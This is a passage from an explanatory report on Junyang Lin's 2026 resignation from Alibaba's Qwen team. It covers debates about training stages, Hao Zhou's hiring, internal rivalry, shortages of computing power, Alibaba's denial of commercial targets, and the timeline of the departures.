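Of the three new models, the one with long solutions had the lowest average before RL and the best results after it. A pretraining group judged only by base-model scores would have had good reason to choose a different mixture. However, the differences were small, the tests covered only mathematics, and among even smaller models the long-solution version did slightly worse than the others.

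Wang and colleagues also provide some support for the other side. They had no part in Llama's original pretraining, but they closed most of its gap with Qwen by training it on another 220 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number used to pretrain Qwen3. A post-training group that receives an unsuitable base model may therefore be able to repair it. But mid-training falls between the pretraining and post-training groups in Alibaba's plan, and none of the accounts specifies which would have been responsible for it.

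*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts a stranger finding by Shao and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math became much better at math tests even when its RL rewards were random or wrong. This is surprising because RL depends on the rewards to single out good answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes several such rewards. One gives each answer 1 or 0 with equal probability, whether or not it is correct. Another gives correct answers 0 and incorrect answers 1.

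Researchers disagree about why Qwen improved anyway:

- *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that Qwen had already seen test questions during pretraining. RL would then have made it easier for the model to recall the answers, without improving its reasoning.
- *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to the RL method itself, which includes a limit, called clipping, on how far one update can change the probability of a token. With random rewards, clipped updates mainly change how widely the model spreads its choices. The experiments used training data that doesn't appear among the published sources for Qwen2.5-Math, although such a list may be incomplete.
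- *Spurious Rewards Paradox* returns to memorization and identifies layers of the network that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. It treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before RL and right afterward. That is a strong assumption, since a model can also start getting a question right for other reasons.

If contamination is even part of the explanation, a post-training group that doesn't know what was in the pretraining data could mistake recall of memorized answers for real improvement. It could guard against this with a good record of the data and a trial run with random rewards. Both require the pretraining group to share what it knows, but the two groups don't need to have the same manager.

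### Text, images and speech

Combining modalities can make a model worse at things it already does well. In his 2025 talk, Lin gave the example of Qwen2.5-Omni, which was built on a language model with 7 billion parameters and could take in text, images, video and audio and reply in text or speech. Lin said it surprised the team by understanding images better than Qwen's specialized vision model of the same size, although AI Engineer points out that it was ahead on one published test and slightly behind on another. But its language and agent skills had declined. Lin thought better data and training methods could restore them.

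By January 2026 he believed the team had largely solved this problem for vision. He said in the keynote that ChinaTalk translated that language models often "get dumber" when developers add vision to them. Qwen's latest vision-language model no longer did, he said, and was roughly as capable as the team's 235-billion-parameter language model.

Qwen advertised efficient mixed training for Qwen3.5, released the following month, but this was a gain in speed and doesn't show that training on images made the model better at language or reasoning. Lin himself had said in 2025 that extra modalities might not make a model more intelligent. He argued that they made it more useful, since an agent can hardly operate a computer if it can't see the screen.

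The evidence therefore supports close cooperation between text and vision specialists mainly because vision training can damage a model's language skills.

Qwen's staff had been working across these boundaries for some time. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) names 38 core contributors to a model that handles text, images, audio and video. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) names 64 for a vision-language model, and 17 people are on both lists. They include Lin, Bowen Yu and Dayiheng Liu. They also include Jingren Zhou, which suggests that some senior people are listed as managers, and neither list describes what anyone did. Even so, separate text and multimodal groups would have had to divide these 17 people between them or share them.

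The plan conflicted most clearly with Lin's ambitions for images. In his 2025 talk, he said Qwen was going to combine image understanding and generation in one model, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4o. The plan, as 36Kr reported it, put those two jobs in separate groups. A joint model would still have been possible, but two groups with different products to finish would have had to agree to build it.

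### Whether connected work needs one manager

These papers show that decisions made early in training can help or harm later stages, and that the people working on one stage need information from those working on the others. None of the papers compares ways of organizing a lab. A shared manager is one way to get that information. Separate groups could also agree to run a short RL trial on each candidate base model before accepting it, which would have revealed the effect that *OctoThinker* found.

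Developers can post-train a model successfully without belonging to the team that pretrained it. LatePost notes that well-known companies, including the coding company Cursor, fine-tune and post-train their products on Qwen models. These companies have to accept the base model as it is, while a company that builds its own models can change it. Being able to change the base model is more useful if the people who find a weakness can get the pretraining group to act on it.

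Large Chinese companies have reached different conclusions. ByteDance organizes work on its main Doubao models by stage and also lets teams in its Seed division compete on the same problem. Tencent became more integrated in 2025, according to LatePost, and put both model training and infrastructure under Shunyu Yao, a former OpenAI researcher. Caixin suggests that the industry is moving toward separation, but if so, Tencent is a large exception.

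Neither company's results show whether integrated or separate teams work better. ByteDance's success with Doubao shows that a lab organized by stage can build competitive models, but ByteDance and Alibaba also differ in computing power, staff and products. LatePost's description of Tencent is brief and doesn't explain how the teams under Yao divide their work. Yao's remarks on "vertical integration" at the January summit don't support Lin's position, because they were about whether one company should build both a model and the application that uses it. Yao said this still worked for consumer products, but for business products, different companies were increasingly building the model and the application.

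A group that only does pretraining can build up expertise across several generations of models, and its improvements can benefit every model in the lab. This case for specialization is weaker in a lab with one main language model, because fewer models would benefit from the improvements.

Jingren Zhou seems to have agreed with much of Lin's technical argument, having said in 2025 that the boundaries between the stages were blurring. In Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*, a translated discussion from Chinese state television, he describes large models as the product of a technology system that engineers optimize as a whole. He included Alibaba's cloud computing in that system as well as the models. On that view, an infrastructure team that worked only for Qwen could look like a step away from integration. Lin wanted to integrate the work inside the Qwen team, while the plan would have integrated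 it one level higher, under Zhou.

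## Hao Zhou's arrival and competition between teams

Jingren Zhou may have begun taking over part of Qwen's training before the reorganization. In January 2026 Alibaba hired Hao Zhou, a Google DeepMind researcher who had worked on reinforcement learning (RL). He soon moved to Tongyi Lab, where he reported to Jingren Zhou rather than Junyang Lin. According to Cheng, Qwen employees questioned executives about Hao Zhou's arrival and the restructuring at the March 4 staff meeting.

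### From Google to Tongyi Lab

Hao Zhou has a bachelor's degree from the University of Science and Technology of China and a doctorate from the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Cheng reports, based on Zhou's LinkedIn profile, that he spent three years at Meta and about four at Google DeepMind. According to TechNode, Google's Gemini 1.0 technical report lists him as a co-lead of work on factual accuracy in Gemini applications. He also contributed to Gemini 3.0 and worked on multi-step RL for models that reason in writing and use tools.

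In multi-step RL, a model acts, sees the result and acts again before a checker scores the outcome. A model looking for the cheapest of several suppliers might search the web, open five pages and run a short program to compare prices before it answers. If the answer is wrong, every step gets the same low score, although perhaps only one was a mistake. Researchers need ways to discourage the bad step without discouraging the good ones.

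Lin's essay on agents shows that he considered this kind of training central to the next generation of models. Alibaba had hired an expert in it and placed him outside Lin's team. Recode China AI reports that the arrival created tension and that Lin did not accept the arrangement easily.

A Qwen insider told 36Kr that Hao Zhou briefly joined Quark, Alibaba's search engine and AI assistant, before transferring to the lab. Recode China AI reports that Jingren Zhou recruited him personally, but Quark was a consumer product outside Jingren Zhou's lab. Perhaps Quark hired him and Jingren Zhou then persuaded him to move, or perhaps Jingren Zhou recruited him for the lab from the start and Quark was only a first stop. Recode China AI compares his hiring to moves by ByteDance and Tencent, which also recruited researchers from Silicon Valley.

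### What job he had

Two rumors put Hao Zhou in charge of Qwen, and neither proved true. On March 4 Willison repeated an unconfirmed account that a researcher from Google's Gemini team had taken charge of Qwen, which would have made him Lin's superior. Cheng mentions a rumor that Hao Zhou would replace Lin and take over the team. According to LatePost, as 杨 retells it, Jingren Zhou temporarily filled Lin's position. In September, The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team* reported that Dayiheng Liu had become head of the Qwen language models.

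Most outlets described Hao Zhou's role as post-training. Zhang reported on March 4 that Zhou had taken over Bowen Yu's duties. A day later, KrASIA's *Alibaba hires DeepMind researcher for Qwen* reported, citing sources, that Alibaba had recruited him to lead post-training research in Yu's place. The brief also misleadingly places the hire after Lin's departure, but Zhou had joined in January. If he had arrived after Lin left, his arrival could not have contributed to Lin's resignation.

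Recode China AI describes a narrower job, leading RL research within post-training. Someone else could then have managed the rest of post-training.

36Kr was more cautious, reporting that many employees believed Hao Zhou would lead post-training but that his formal role and reporting line were still under discussion. In the same article, it also said he reported directly to Jingren Zhou, so that arrangement was probably provisional. 36Kr's account of the situation on March 4 is the most convincing, because an undecided role would explain why other well-placed sources described it differently.

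It was unclear for months who led post-training. Liu was reportedly acting head after Lin left, and 钛媒体's *林俊旸出走三个月后，阿里用Token Foundry结束了英雄时代*, a commentary from June 2026, still lists post-training among Liu's responsibilities. Liu may have managed the staff while Hao Zhou led the research. By November, when the Qwen team denied a rumor that Hao Zhou had left, 凤凰网's *Qwen后训练负责人周浩离职？* (2026) and TechNode both described him as the head of post-training.

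### Why the reporting line mattered

The head of a training stage decides which experiments to run, who works on them and when a model is ready. When Yu reported to Lin, Lin could overrule any of those decisions. He had no such authority over Hao Zhou, who, like Lin, reported to Jingren Zhou. If they disagreed, Lin could try to persuade Hao Zhou or ask their manager to intervene.

A company can take a stage of training away from a team's lead without announcing a reorganization. It can hire someone for that stage, have them report to the lead's manager, and gradually move work and people to them, while the team keeps its name and its place on the organization chart. Lin thought the stages belonged together, so losing control of post-training would have removed much of the reason for an integrated team.

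It is unclear how much control Lin had lost by the time he resigned. The March reports don't give the date Hao Zhou began reporting to Jingren Zhou, or describe Hao Zhou giving instructions to Yu's staff before Yu left. If Hao Zhou spent February on his own research, Lin had a new potential rival but had not yet lost a department.

The reporting line may also have been routine, since labs often have a senior recruit report to the head until they decide on a permanent job for that person. Lin and Yu would still have had reason to worry, because many colleagues expected Hao Zhou to get Yu's job.

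### Racing teams against each other

Yicai offered a different explanation of these tensions on March 6. *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026) cited one source close to the model's developer who tied Lin's departure to competition that Alibaba had set up between its own teams. Several large Chinese internet companies use this practice, which Lu calls the "racehorse" mechanism. When a project is strategically important or its outcome is very uncertain, the company lets several teams start at once and try different approaches.

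Having more than one team can raise a company's chance of success. Suppose each team has a 40% chance of succeeding, and one team's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Two teams will both fail 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so the chance of at least one success is 64%. A third team raises it to 78%, a smaller gain for about the same cost. Teams that use the same data and methods will also tend to fail together, so a second team is most useful when it tries something really different.

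If the teams have to share a fixed supply of chips, each team's chance will fall. In this example, two teams do better than one only if each still has at least about a 23% chance. That may be realistic for small experiments, but it is harder for a large pretraining run, where having half the chips means training a smaller model or waiting much longer. Qwen employees already complained of limited computing power, so a race would have made the shortage worse.

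A race can also damage trust. A team that discovers a better way to filter data, or learns that an expensive method doesn't work, helps its rival by sharing the news. The losing team's project may be closed, and its members may blame getting too few machines instead of their own approach. At Tongyi Lab, they could have blamed Jingren Zhou, who managed the competing leads. Lin wanted more communication between specialists, and a race would have discouraged it.

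### Lin and Steven Hoi

According to Lu's source, Lin had been competing with Steven Hoi, the Alibaba vice president whose Chinese name is Zhuhong Xu. Hoi studied computer science at Tsinghua University and completed a doctorate at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in 2006. The Standard's *AI expert joins Alibaba as VP* also reports that he founded HyperGAI, an applied AI research company. He had been a tenured professor at Singapore Management University and managing director of Salesforce Research Asia.

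Hoi's work overlapped with Tongyi Lab's from the start. Early in 2025, a few weeks before his appointment, Alibaba had split its AI operations into two divisions, one for consumer products and the other for foundation models and business tools. Hoi joined the consumer division, but Chen's *Alibaba bolsters consumer AI team with expert Steven Hoi* cites a report in the Chinese outlet Jiemian that his job included developing multimodal foundation models and researching agents. When he moved to Tongyi Lab in September, two leads from separate divisions began reporting to the same person.

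Lu's source said that Hoi's results in the race were not ideal, while Lin's team delivered Qwen3.5 over the Chinese New Year holiday. The source expected Hao Zhou to be the next competitor. Lu doesn't report what Hoi and Lin were competing to build, how Alibaba would choose a winner or how many people and chips each had. Qwen3.5 was a strong entry if the goal was a multimodal model, but it would not have decided the race if the goal was a model to control robots, which LatePost reported that both teams were developing.

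Other reporting supports the background to this account, but not the race itself.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Hoi reported to Jingren Zhou | Alibaba confirmed it to Little Cat in September 2025 |
| Hao Zhou reported to Jingren Zhou | 36Kr, Zhang and Recode China AI also reported it |
| Hoi's team and Qwen did overlapping work | LatePost reported it for robotics models |
| Alibaba set Lin and Hoi to race | Lu's source only |
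| Hoi's results were disappointing | Lu's source only |
| Hao Zhou would be the next competitor | Lu's source only, as a prediction |

Two teams can end up doing the same work without anyone planning for them to compete. Qwen had expanded partly on its own initiative, and insiders described Hoi's transfer as a way to concentrate resources. Alibaba could have concentrated its people on one problem and still let them compete, but no source, including Alibaba, described the transfer that way.

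Lin's lead over his rival in this account is also odd. A team lead would normally expect more people and machines after delivering a major release while a rival struggled. The source seems to have thought that success brought Lin only another competitor. That is plausible, but an imminent loss of responsibilities explains the timing of his resignation more directly.

### A race and a split at the same lab

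Yicai published both explanations for Lin's departure. On March 4 Zhang linked it closely to the planned split, and two days later Lu linked it to the race without mentioning the split. A race requires at least two teams doing the same work, but under the split, 36Kr reported, Qwen's image specialists would have merged with the Wan team, which would have left one.

The reorganization might have been the next step after the competition, since a company that has several teams compete eventually has to choose an approach and combine its people. But if Lin's team had won, it is hard to see why Alibaba would then reduce Lin's responsibilities. Alibaba may have judged the teams on something that Lu's source didn't mention, or the split may have had little to do with the competition.

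Alibaba might have kept competing teams in robotics, where nobody knew which approach would succeed, while dividing its established language model work by training stage.

The simplest way to reconcile them is to read "race" more loosely. Lin, Hoi and Hao Zhou all reported to one manager and needed staff, chips and his support, so they could be rivals even while working on different things. The split would have created more leads in the same position. This reading fits Lu's own explanation that Hao Zhou's reporting line intensified competition "by adding another peer-level leader".

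Hao Zhou's arrival is hard to describe as a race between teams in the strict sense. Such a race would have required a separate team working alongside Yu's, and none of the March accounts describes one. If he simply took over Yu's job, he would have led Qwen's only post-training group, with no other team to race against.

Alibaba sometimes built similar models in separate units. According to 字母榜's *成立Token Foundry事业部，阿里大模型加速冲刺SOTA* (2026), Alibaba's Future Life Lab, led by Bo Zheng, released a video generation model called Happy Horse in April 2026, although Tongyi Lab already had its own, Wan. Alibaba brought the two labs together in June. The overlap makes parallel development at Alibaba more credible, but it is not evidence that executives deliberately set Lin against Hoi.

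At the March 4 meeting, executives said the restructuring had nothing to do with internal politics and that competing in large models was not solely Qwen's responsibility. Employees worried about rival teams could have taken the second statement to mean that Alibaba would also back other teams, but it could equally have been a promise of more support from the rest of the company.

钛媒体's June commentary noted that nobody involved had publicly explained the departures, and dismissed all the explanations in circulation as speculation. Calling the split speculation goes too far, because several outlets reported it from their own sources. The label is fairer for the race, since the only account of it still comes from one anonymous person.

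## Computing power, staff and commercial pressure

Alibaba's AI teams all needed chips and headcount from the same company, whether or not it deliberately set them against each other. A reorganization changes which manager can request these and who decides between the requests. When Junyang Lin ran every stage of Qwen's training, he could presumably pause an image experiment to free chips for a reinforcement learning run. Under the planned split, only Jingren Zhou could have made that decision.

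Alibaba's products also needed chips for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Inference competes with training for computing power, and Recode China AI expected Alibaba's promotion of its Qwen app to move chips from research to inference. Research is easier to cut because users notice at once when an app slows down, while a delayed experiment mostly frustrates the people running it.

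### Team sizes

Qwen's core team had slightly more than 100 people. Reports often compare it with Seed, the ByteDance division that trains the models behind the Doubao app, but disagree about Seed's size. Cheng puts it at close to 2,000 people, while 36Kr's English edition of the same article gives nearly 1,000, so one of them probably contains a translation error. *Alibaba Aims to Become a “Token Factory” in the AI Agent Era* (Sun, 2026) also gives 2,000 and credits news reports, which may be based on Cheng's article.

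Qwen's number also covers only the core of one team, while Seed's covers a whole division, including a group that worked on AI for science, according to 钛媒体. A fairer comparison is between Seed and all of Tongyi Lab's model teams, which had a few hundred people. If that means about 300, ByteDance still had three to seven times as many people, but not ten to twenty times. A small team also suffers more when people leave, and Sun reports that Chang Zhou took more than a dozen key members along to ByteDance in 2024.

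Qwen's small team had released more than 400 open models since 2023. Some of that variety began as a way to save computing power. According to ChinaTalk's translation, Lin told the January 2026 summit in Beijing that the team had built a model with 1.8 billion parameters because it didn't have the computing power to run every experiment on one with 7 billion. A junior colleague suggested releasing it so that students with few chips could finish their degrees. Phone makers then asked for a model between the two sizes, and the range kept growing. But each new model took staff and chips that the team could have used for its largest ones.

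### Zhou's answer on March 4

At the March 4 staff meeting, employees asked Jingren Zhou why outside customers could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud while the company's own team was short of chips and headcount. In Geopolitechs' translation of 36Kr's report, the customers they mentioned included startups building large models, which could compete with Qwen.

Zhou acknowledged that the team was short of resources. He attributed the difference between internal and external access to "historical" reasons and said the company was working on a broader plan, but gave no details of either. In Cheng's translation, Zhou said the team had long worked under these limits, while in Geopolitechs' translation he described only its current situation. Several Qwen insiders had already told 36Kr that the shortage was longstanding and had slowed the development of new models.

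Zhou held senior posts in both the cloud business and the lab, but he may not have had the power to solve the problem. Recode China AI reports that he suggested at the meeting that he, too, had been marginalized. It also reports that Eddie Wu apologized for communicating poorly about the limits on computing power and insisted that Qwen had always been his first priority.

A likely explanation is financial, although neither executive gave it. When a startup rents chips, its payment counts as cloud revenue that quarter. When Qwen's researchers use the same chips, the company bears the cost, and any return comes later and is hard to trace. A cloud company that judges itself by sales will tend to serve customers first unless a senior executive reserves chips for research.

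### Lin on Chinese and American computing power

Lin had publicly complained about a shortage of computing power less than two months earlier, at the January summit. He estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much as China. He also said that OpenAI and other American companies put a huge amount of their computing power into research on the next generation of models, while "just fulfilling delivery requirements" used up most of his side's. He didn't define delivery, but earlier that day he had said that much of the team's work was tied to Alibaba Cloud's customers. Their needs were so varied that Qwen also supplied them with tools such as safety filters.

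The moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin said 20% and called that optimistic, according to Geopolitechs' transcript. Business Today (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported the answer as less than 20% and said that executives at the summit had pointed to limited computing power and American export controls on chips.

Alibaba had fewer chips than its American rivals partly because of export controls. But an internal decision made it easier for startups to rent Alibaba's chips than for Qwen to get them, and this was the part of the problem that Wu and Zhou could change.

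### How free models are supposed to make money

Alibaba hopes to earn back the cost of its open models through its cloud business. A source close to Alibaba Cloud told Lu that the company didn't expect models alone to protect it from competitors, because models would eventually become basic infrastructure. It expected to make its money by selling computing power, and open models would give it the global reputation it needed to do so.

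A company that adopts a Qwen model can use it in three ways:

- It can run the model on its own machines, or on another company's cloud, and pay Alibaba nothing.
- It can rent machines from Alibaba Cloud and run the model there, which brings in revenue from computing power.
- It can leave the running to Alibaba and pay for each use through an API, a connection that lets its software send requests to the model.

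Only the first is entirely free, but a download looks the same in all three cases. Even when a Qwen user pays Alibaba Cloud, it is hard to know whether the open model brought in that customer or the customer would have chosen Alibaba anyway. Cheng notes the same difficulty at Meta, which spent billions of dollars on its open Llama models without a return that outsiders could identify in its accounts.

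LatePost reported that some people inside Alibaba questioned giving its models away because doing so might reduce what the company could earn by selling access to them through an API. ByteDance, Alibaba's main rival in this market, kept its models closed. Yangqing Jia, a former Alibaba executive now at Nvidia, wrote after Lin's resignation that balancing open source and business is hard for any company. He gave the software company Databricks as an example of success and RethinkDB, an admired open-source database whose company shut down in 2016, as an example of failure. He called the idea of friction inside Alibaba "pure speculation", but said it would be unusual if there were none.

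By the time Lin left, Alibaba had already compromised by keeping its best models closed, a practice that *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* dates to late 2025. This protects API sales of those models, but the open ones have to attract customers without being Alibaba's best.

### What the market figures measure

Lu relies mainly on figures from IDC, a market research company, to argue that Qwen's popularity had not become commercial success. In the first half of 2025, ByteDance's Volcano Engine had 49.2% of China's AI cloud market and Alibaba Cloud had 27%. Yicai Global (2025) adds that Baidu had 17% and that IDC based these shares on the number of tokens processed by models on public clouds, which totaled about 537 trillion in those six months.

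Other figures make Alibaba look much stronger.

| What the figure covers | Period | Alibaba Cloud | Volcano Engine | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens handled for businesses on public clouds (IDC) | First half of 2025 | 27% | 49.2% | Lu |
| The same | All of 2025 | not given | 49.5% | Cheng |
| AI cloud services | 2025, published in September | about 36% | well behind Alibaba | GMT Eight |
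| All cloud infrastructure (Omdia) | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 37% | not given | Business Wire |

The full-year figure comes from Cheng's *How ByteDance’s Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China’s MaaS market*. MaaS, or model as a service, means running models for customers who pay by use. Volcano Engine kept its share while the market grew 16-fold in a year, to 1,944 trillion tokens. IDC leaves out ByteDance's own apps, so Doubao's popularity did not directly inflate the result, but low prices did affect it. Volcano Engine charged less per token than the industry average, so its share of revenue, although still the largest, was a few percentage points lower than its share of tokens.

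*GMT Eight's Alibaba widens lead in China’s AI cloud (2025)* and the Omdia figures that Business Wire published cover broader markets than IDC's token count. Alibaba wants its open models to bring in businesses that rent its machines, but when a business runs a downloaded Qwen model on those machines, IDC probably doesn't count the tokens because the business isn't calling the model through the cloud's own service. IDC's figures are therefore good evidence that Alibaba was losing to ByteDance in selling access to models, but weaker evidence that open models had failed to bring in cloud customers.

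Lu also points to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Qwen was not among its five most used models in the week of February 16 to 22, 2026. The top five included MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, all Chinese. DeepSeek's models had about 50 million downloads in total, against more than a billion for Qwen, so downloads were a poor guide to use on OpenRouter. But Alibaba unveiled Qwen3.5 on Lunar New Year's Eve, the first day of that week, so developers had barely had time to switch. OpenRouter's figures also leave out people who run a model on their own machines, as many users of small open models do.

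### How the business stood later in 2026

Cloud sales grew quickly after Lin left. In the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026, revenue from Alibaba's cloud and computing segment rose 53% from a year earlier to 61 billion yuan, or about $9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026). 程's *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (2026) reports that AI-related products brought in 17.9 billion yuan and that their revenue had at least doubled year on year for 13 quarters in a row. Alibaba said AI products drove much of the growth in sales to outside customers, according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* (2026).

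That run of growth began long before the reorganization, so Alibaba's AI revenue was already rising fast when executives questioned Qwen's commercial value. They may have been more worried about losing ground to ByteDance than about a lack of sales. The revenue figures don't separate customers who came to Alibaba through an open model from other customers.

Downloads kept rising too. In August 2026 Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that people had downloaded its open models more than 3 billion times in six months, and that developers had made more than 300,000 derivatives. That many downloads would be about three times Qwen's all-time total as of March, unless Alibaba had changed how it counts them.

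Alibaba was also spending far more on computing. Its capital spending rose 60% in the September quarter, and its cash outflows exceeded inflows by 34.5 billion yuan, which the company attributed mainly to cloud infrastructure, according to 东方财富网's *阿里最新财报：云外部收入增长64%，下一代超节点产品计划明年一季度推出* (2026). This fits the executives' promise of more resources, but the accounts don't show how the new machines were split between researchers and paying customers, which the employees had asked about.

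### The Lunar New Year contest

Alibaba also wanted Qwen to succeed with consumers. It launched the Qwen app in November 2025 and promoted it over the Lunar New Year holiday in February. *Alibaba steps up focus on Qwen LLM* (Li, 2026) reports that Alibaba put 3 billion yuan (about $435 million) into the campaign, three times what Tencent spent on cash gifts for users of its Yuanbao app. ByteDance's Doubao had an exclusive partnership with the televised New Year gala.

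According to the analytics company QuestMobile, Doubao peaked at 145 million daily active users during the holiday, Qwen at 73.5 million and Yuanbao at 40.5 million. Qwen had grown fast, reaching half of Doubao's audience within about three months. LatePost reported that the campaign had not significantly narrowed the gap, while Recode China AI wrote that Qwen had closed some of it. The user figures are peaks from a period of heavy spending, so they don't show how many people kept using the apps.

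A separate business unit ran the app, while Lin's team supplied models. A better model may matter little to people who came for a discount. Shunyu Yao of Tencent had told the January summit that the number of daily users of consumer products often doesn't rise as the model gets more intelligent, and sometimes falls. If so, the app's user numbers were a poor way to judge the researchers.

### The verdict on Qwen3.5

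LatePost reported that some Alibaba executives were not fully satisfied with Qwen3.5 and called it a "half-finished product". LatePost did not name the executives or explain what they thought was missing. They might have meant the model's abilities, its readiness for the app and for cloud customers, or the release of the Qwen3.5 family in stages over several weeks.

Outsiders were more positive, though some of their praise was for other models in the family. Willison called the open Qwen3.5 models remarkable. Elon Musk praised the "intelligence density" of the small models, according to Caixin, but these came out on March 2, two weeks after the release that the executives had criticized. The 9-billion-parameter model's strong test results are weak evidence of the flagship's quality.

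Recode China AI did assess a larger model, Qwen3.5-Plus, and called it ambitious and inventive but not the best open model. Three Chinese rivals, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu), had been challenging Qwen in tests for six months. Cheng similarly found Qwen's flagships competitive but under strain. An executive who wanted the best model in China had some reason to be disappointed, although "half-finished" seems harsh for a model family that outside developers liked so much.

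### Alibaba's denial of commercial targets

After Lin resigned, a rumor spread that Alibaba had begun to judge its model researchers by how many people used its app. Feng (2026), a software developer, lists the rumor among the explanations circulating on X in the blog post *Shockwaves at Alibaba Qwen*, and warns that some of the details were hard to verify.

Alibaba responded on March 5, telling China Daily that it had never assessed the base-model team on commercial metrics such as daily active users (DAU), and that Qwen's goal was to push the limits of model intelligence and move toward artificial general intelligence, Li reported. 钛媒体 quotes similar wording in Chinese, that Alibaba had never set the team "commercial KPIs such as DAU" (KPIs are performance targets). *Sources*, a China Daily article by a different Cheng (2026), reports that the company also rejected claims that it planned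 to introduce targets tied to user numbers.

Taken at face value, the denial means that the base-model team had no formal commercial targets up to March 5, including for revenue, since daily users were only an example. For the future, the reported wording rules out only targets based on user numbers. The company did not address how it divided chips between research and paying customers, or whether executives considered commercial results when deciding a team's budget and structure. LatePost's report that Alibaba was continuously evaluating Qwen's results and value is compatible with the denial, because managers can put a team under commercial pressure without giving it a sales target.

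钛媒体 argues that Alibaba would not have needed to mention commercial targets unless they had become a serious issue inside or outside the company. That is true but doesn't prove much, because a false rumor on X would also have called for a denial. Better evidence of Alibaba's priorities came eleven days later, when it put Tongyi Lab into a new business group under Wu. His memo to staff, as Sun quotes it, gave the group the mission to "create tokens, deliver tokens, apply tokens".

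## The resignations and whether Lin chose to leave

Eddie Wu accepted Junyang Lin's resignation on March 5, 2026, the same day Alibaba issued its denial about commercial targets. By then people inside and outside the company were arguing about whether Lin had wanted to leave. A Qwen contributor had written on X that leaving wasn't Lin's choice. 36Kr had confirmed that Lin submitted a resignation, but he could have done that without wanting to leave.

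### The week of March 2

All times here are Beijing time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2, evening | The Qwen team releases four small Qwen3.5 models |
| March 3, afternoon | Lin submits his resignation |
| March 4, 00:11 | Lin announces on X that he is stepping down |
| March 4, about 13:00 | Tongyi Lab holds an emergency staff meeting |
| March 4, about 14:00 | Lin tells colleagues on WeChat to carry on |
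| March 5 | Wu approves the resignation and writes to staff |
| March 7 | Lin posts a farewell, reportedly on his last day |

Lin gave no public sign that he was about to leave. In late February he was still sharing job advertisements for Qwen's coding agent, according to Geopolitechs' translation of LatePost's report. After the March 2 release, he thanked Elon Musk on X for praising the new models.

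LatePost reported that a small circle in the team heard about the resignation on March 3 and that one colleague broke down in tears. Most of the team seems to have found out from X. Lin's post read "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." and had more than 5,000 likes by 4 a.m. It was still March 3 in Europe and America then, which is probably why Feng gives that date.

The post mentioned Qwen but not Alibaba. Taibo's *Lin Junyang, the leader of Alibaba's Qianwen Big Model, has stepped down* (2026) suggested that Lin might only be moving to another part of the company, and City News Service could not establish whether he was leaving Alibaba entirely. That afternoon he wrote a message on WeChat, which Willison's *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* (2026) rendered with Google Translate as "Brothers of Qwen, continue as originally planned, no problem". The message didn't settle the question,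 because Lin could have written it while negotiating to stay or after deciding to go.

Accounts also differ on how far Lin's formal resignation had progressed. According to the AI-generated digest of Caixin's profile, Lin had completed his resignation procedures by March 3 and posted "A Toast to Myself" on WeChat. In Cheng's adaptation for KrASIA, 36Kr reported that he had not finalized the details with Alibaba as of March 4. CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) dates Wu's approval to March 5. Most likely Lin finished his part on March 3 and the company took two more days to accept.

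Caixin's digest gives Saturday, March 7, as Lin's last day. 凤凰网's *林俊旸和Manus，双双回到原点* (2026) says he left as soon as he resigned, but it also quotes him recalling his last day, when colleagues applauded and he held back tears. He may have said goodbye at the office on Friday and posted his farewell on Saturday. In it, he wrote that this was all he could do for Qwen. 杨 adds that Lin said he had done his utmost for the team, Alibaba Cloud and the group, and encouraged his successors to keep going.

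### Who left with him

Bowen Yu, the head of post-training, resigned on March 4, according to Caixin and LatePost. Zhang gives March 2, which would mean that Yu left before Lin resigned and that losing him could have been one of Lin's reasons for leaving. March 4 is better supported, because Caixin and LatePost had their own sources and Li, writing for China Daily, also places Yu's announcement shortly after Lin's. Yu joined ByteDance eight days later. That is quick for a senior job, so he had probably been talking to ByteDance before he resigned, although none of the accounts reports this.

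The sources conflict more seriously on when Binyuan Hui, who had led the coding models, left. 36Kr's list of people who announced their departures along with Lin, which Willison reproduces, includes Hui. Feng also reports that Hui announced his departure that day, but Caixin and LatePost report that he left in January. The confusion may come from a change to Hui's X profile. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Tech Lead Steps Down After Major Model Push* (2026) relays TechCrunch's observation that Hui had added "formerly" to his Qwen job there, though it was unclear when.

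Hui therefore most likely left in January, though his exit wasn't widely noticed until March, so it was not a reaction to Lin's. *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit* (Pan and Chen, 2026) describes Lin as the third senior Qwen executive to leave that year, presumably after Hui and Yu.

Kaixin Li, a core contributor to Qwen3.5 and to the vision and coding models, announced his departure on the same day as Lin. According to Feng, Qwen had planned to open a technical outpost in Singapore, and Kaixin Li wrote in his farewell note that he was leaving because the plan was no longer viable without Lin. So at least this departure was a consequence of Lin's. The Singapore plan suggests that the team had expected to grow under Lin, though Feng doesn't give a date for it.

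Nobody published a count of how many others resigned. According to Willison's translation of 36Kr, "many young researchers" resigned that day, while in Cheng's adaptation several of them reportedly submitted resignation letters. Alibaba told China Daily that the team remained stable and rejected talk of a "collective resignation". The core team had slightly more than 100 people, so even a dozen resignations would have left almost nine in ten still there. The company's description could therefore be accurate even if the losses were serious.

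### What executives told the staff

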